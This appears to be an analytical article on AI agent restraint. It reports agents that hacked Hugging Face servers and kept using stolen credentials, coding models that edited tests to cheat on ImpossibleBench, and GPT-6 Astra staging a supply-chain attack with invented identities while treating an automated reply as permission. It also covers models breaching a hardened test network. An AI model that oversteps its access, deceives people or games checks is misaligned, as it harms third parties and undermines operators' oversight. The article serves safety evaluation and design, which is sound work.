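Another agent held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers. It decided against doing either because of the ethical risk, and as far as the investigators know, it never did. But it kept using its stolen Hugging Face credentials.

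A third agent found that the hijacked application at Modal had access to email credentials. It considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent because the email might be social engineering. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first seems to have obeyed. The vetoing agent appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and devised the malicious dataset, so it apparently objected to sending an email under false pretences despite being willing to break into a company's servers.

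One possible explanation is that the agents' assigned task was hacking. They may have recognised deceiving a person as wrong more easily than exploiting a server, which resembled that task. However, AISI's agents did deceive people in their hacking test, so models do not reliably make this distinction.

No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it, and some raised the matter on the message board instead. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of telling a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 1,000.

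The lack of an obvious way to report problems probably discouraged many agents at once, so their silence does not show what they would have done if they had one. Still, the agents who remarked that they had nobody to tell did not look for a way to report, although agents on the same board had found ways into several companies' systems. Operators could give every agent a tool for reporting problems to staff. This would take little effort, and if an agent never used the tool, the operator would learn something about the model.

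### Changing the wording, changing the access

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) examines how coding models behave on impossible tasks, where the tests contradict the specification. A model can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that treats the tested cases differently.

The researchers compared four prompts, all of which told the model in capital letters not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked it to follow the specification and pass every test, which it could not do without cheating. Stricter prompts told the model to evaluate the tests critically, said that a correct implementation mattered more than passing flawed tests, or forbade it to tailor the code to the tests. The choice of prompt significantly changed how often models cheated on the impossible tasks, but made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable ones.

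The loosest prompt already included the prohibition, so the improvement must have come from what the other prompts added. They specified which demand the model should give up when it couldn't meet them all. An operator can do the same by stating that staying in scope takes priority over finishing the task and that reporting failure is acceptable.

The operator can also easily make the test files read-only, which turns "do not modify the tests" into a hard boundary, but a model that can read the tests can still write code that satisfies only them. Hiding the tests prevents this too, but it also removes feedback that an honest programmer would use.

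In OpenAI's experiment after the Hugging Face incident, a production prompt and harness together could reduce compromises of out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but the cause of this reduction is harder to identify. OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. A production harness can withhold tools or require approval for some actions, and either measure would lower the rate of compromises without making the model more restrained.

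OpenAI calls the result preliminary and gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. If the rate fell from 50 to 0.5 per cent, 20,000 runs would still produce about 100 compromises. OpenAI also doesn't name the models it tested. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack, so the experiment may not have included that model.

Anthropic's replays isolated the effect of the wording better because they changed only one passage of the transcript. An operator's note prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 every time, while a reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 after three steps.

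To separate the effect of the instruction from that of enforcement, a tester could run the same task in four versions, with and without the prohibition, and with the connection open or closed in each case. The tester should count attempts as well as successes. If agents rarely try a closed connection, the instruction is probably working. If they often try it and fail, only the boundary is stopping them, and a more capable model may get through. OpenAI's long-running model got through in the NanoGPT case, where earlier models could not find a way out.

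### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI points out that AISI's July prompts did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI tried clearer instructions in a later simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with its classifiers off and no live systems within reach. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

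Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the attack. AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, which put it in much the same position as an agent stuck on an impossible task. Astra then chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several identities. It used them to submit harmless contributions first and to post comments supporting the malicious one, until the simulated project's reviewer accepted it.

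AISI then changed the instructions to limit the scope to listed systems inside the test environment, but Astra still occasionally carried out the whole attack. The word "occasionally" suggests the new wording helped, though Help Net Security gives no rate for these runs. Astra sometimes justified an attack by claiming it was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was right, but the reply left the decision to the model. If nobody is available to answer, an automated reply should refuse anything outside the written scope.

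AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. A model that notices it is in a simulation may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better because it thinks somebody is watching. Some of the instructions said that there was no internet connection, so a model that then found what looked like the internet had good reason to think it was in a simulation. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

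By contrast, Astra showed more restraint than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, take excessive access or get around controls in realistic work settings.

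Both sets of results could be accurate. A model has to be capable as well as willing to complete a supply-chain attack, so Sol may have started more attacks than it finished. This is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also carried out a range of unapproved activities more often than Sol. More likely, Astra has learned to respect a stated target in the situations OpenAI trained and tested it on, and this restraint carries over poorly to a long attack in which it has failed repeatedly.

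Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI has since suspended the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

### The argument against trusting the model's judgement

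Results like these support a view that many security specialists held already, that an operator's safety should never depend on what the model decides. When Willison read about AISI's July test, he was most surprised that the agents had no network sandbox at all. One can set out the argument like this:

1. A control protects people only to the extent that its operator knows in advance when it will hold.
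2. Nobody knows this about a model's restraint.
3. Operators run agents in such large numbers that even rare lapses will occur, and some will cause harm that nobody can undo.
4. A hard boundary holds whatever the model decides.
5. An operator should therefore give an agent only the access that would be tolerable if the model ignored every instruction.

The first premise is right when the possible harm is serious but too strict when it is minor. People rely every day on colleagues whose judgement they know only roughly. Similarly, an agent that usually follows instructions is reliable enough to tidy a backed-up folder of test files.

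The evidence for the second premise is strong. Restraint has varied with how the prompt was worded, how far the instruction was from the action, whether the task could be done honestly and whether other agents were present. Knowing that an action is wrong is not a dependable safeguard either. Many of the Hugging Face attackers knew that what they were doing was wrong, and in AISI's follow-up Mythos 5 would agree that its attack was harmful and then carry it out. Researchers can describe some of the conditions that weaken restraint, but they cannot list them all.

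The fourth premise is the weak one, because a sufficiently capable model may still get past a boundary that doesn't depend on the model's decisions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its design. AISI gave the models a machine on the network, no credentials for the company's Windows systems, and the goal of gaining administrative control of the research division.

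GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing costs.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no human or AI defenders responding to alerts, AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections, and the software lacked recent security updates. Specialists had designed the network to be hard to enter, but a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC warns against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

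AISI had told the models to break in, so the result measures their ability, not their restraint. But if a model could break a boundary within a day, and the boundary holds through months of ordinary work, it probably holds partly because the model doesn't try. The operator is then depending on the model's judgement, perhaps without knowing it. Cutting the agent off from every other system would remove most of this dependence, but many jobs need access to some of them.

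The conclusion is still good advice as a starting point, particularly for access the task doesn't require. But an operator can't meet the standard of "never" once the agent has both a demanding job and the skill to attack the systems around it. AISI says sandboxing and monitoring may be needed in addition to OpenAI's standard safeguards, but that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

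### What only restraint can limit

Permissions cannot express every limit that matters, such as ExploitGym's rule about which vulnerability to use. For these limits, the operator can decide not to give the agent the job, have somebody review its work, or rely on the model to obey. Review still depends on the model being honest about what it has done.

Restraint can also limit harm after a boundary has failed. The agent that declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers had a key that let it do either. Anthropic's research model eventually stopped its attack for similar reasons, when it recognised that the company was real. Both decisions prevented further harm, and no network rule would have produced them.

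How much a model's restraint adds depends on how the boundary failed. If a connection that should be closed is open in one run in 1,000, and a model that finds it open stops nine times out of ten, the model oversteps in one run in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates is reasonable because the network mistake and the model's decision have separate causes, unless the operator has also misinformed the model about the connection. But nine out of ten may be too high. In replays, Anthropic's research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

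The same calculation does not work for a boundary that the agent defeats. An agent that has exploited a vulnerability to get past a firewall has already acted without restraint, so the operator can't expect it to stop nine times out of ten once it is through. Restraint helps earlier, by reducing the number of agents that attack the firewall at all. This is valuable even when the firewall is good, because every attempt could find an unknown flaw.

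Training for restraint can also make an agent less useful. One that stops at every obstacle is of little use for long tasks, and OpenAI wants its models to be persistent and sometimes to find shortcuts. A model also has to distinguish deliberate limits from broken tools. Operators can make this easier by labelling limits clearly, for example with an error message that says the network has blocked a connection on purpose.

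### Rare failures in a million runs

Newer models follow instructions better than older ones, and most runs end without incident, which gives some reason to rely on a model's restraint. However, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, argues that measurements from everyday tasks cannot support general claims about a model's alignment.

Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a month. In one task out of 1,000, the agent gets stuck and has a way to go out of bounds. It overreaches in 30 per cent of those tasks, about as often as Astra did in AISI's simulation, and never in the others. The agent will then overreach 300 times a month. Yet a test of 1,000 ordinary tasks has a 74 per cent chance of finding no overreach, because the expected number of cases in such a test is 0.3.

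A clean test of 1,000 runs is weak evidence of a model's restraint. If a model overreaches in none of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range. For 1,000 runs that is 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases a month at the company's million runs a month. The company would need about three million clean runs to be as confident that the average is no more than one case a month.

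Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Employees make mistakes too, and companies still trust them with dangerous access, but employees differ in character, so some will object to a plan that others accept. Of the 533 agents on the board, fewer than 10 per cent stayed out of the attack, and one agent's discovery was enough to give the others a way in.

Better restraint would still help. If the company could cut overreach a hundredfold, as OpenAI's experiment suggests may be possible, its 300 cases a month would fall to three. A hard boundary that stopped 99 per cent of the remaining attempts would reduce that to about one case every three years. But where permissions cannot express the limit, the boundary would not stop any attempts, and the company would still have three cases a month.

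Testers can find such failures much faster by creating the situations that produce them. In the example, ten runs with a stuck agent and a way out would have a 97 per cent chance of showing at least one case of overreach, whereas 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show none. AISI used information from earlier incidents in this way and thinks its methods could be scaled up substantially. But the methods depend on someone having seen the failure before, and AISI says that how to spot failures no earlier model has shown is still an urgent, open technical question.
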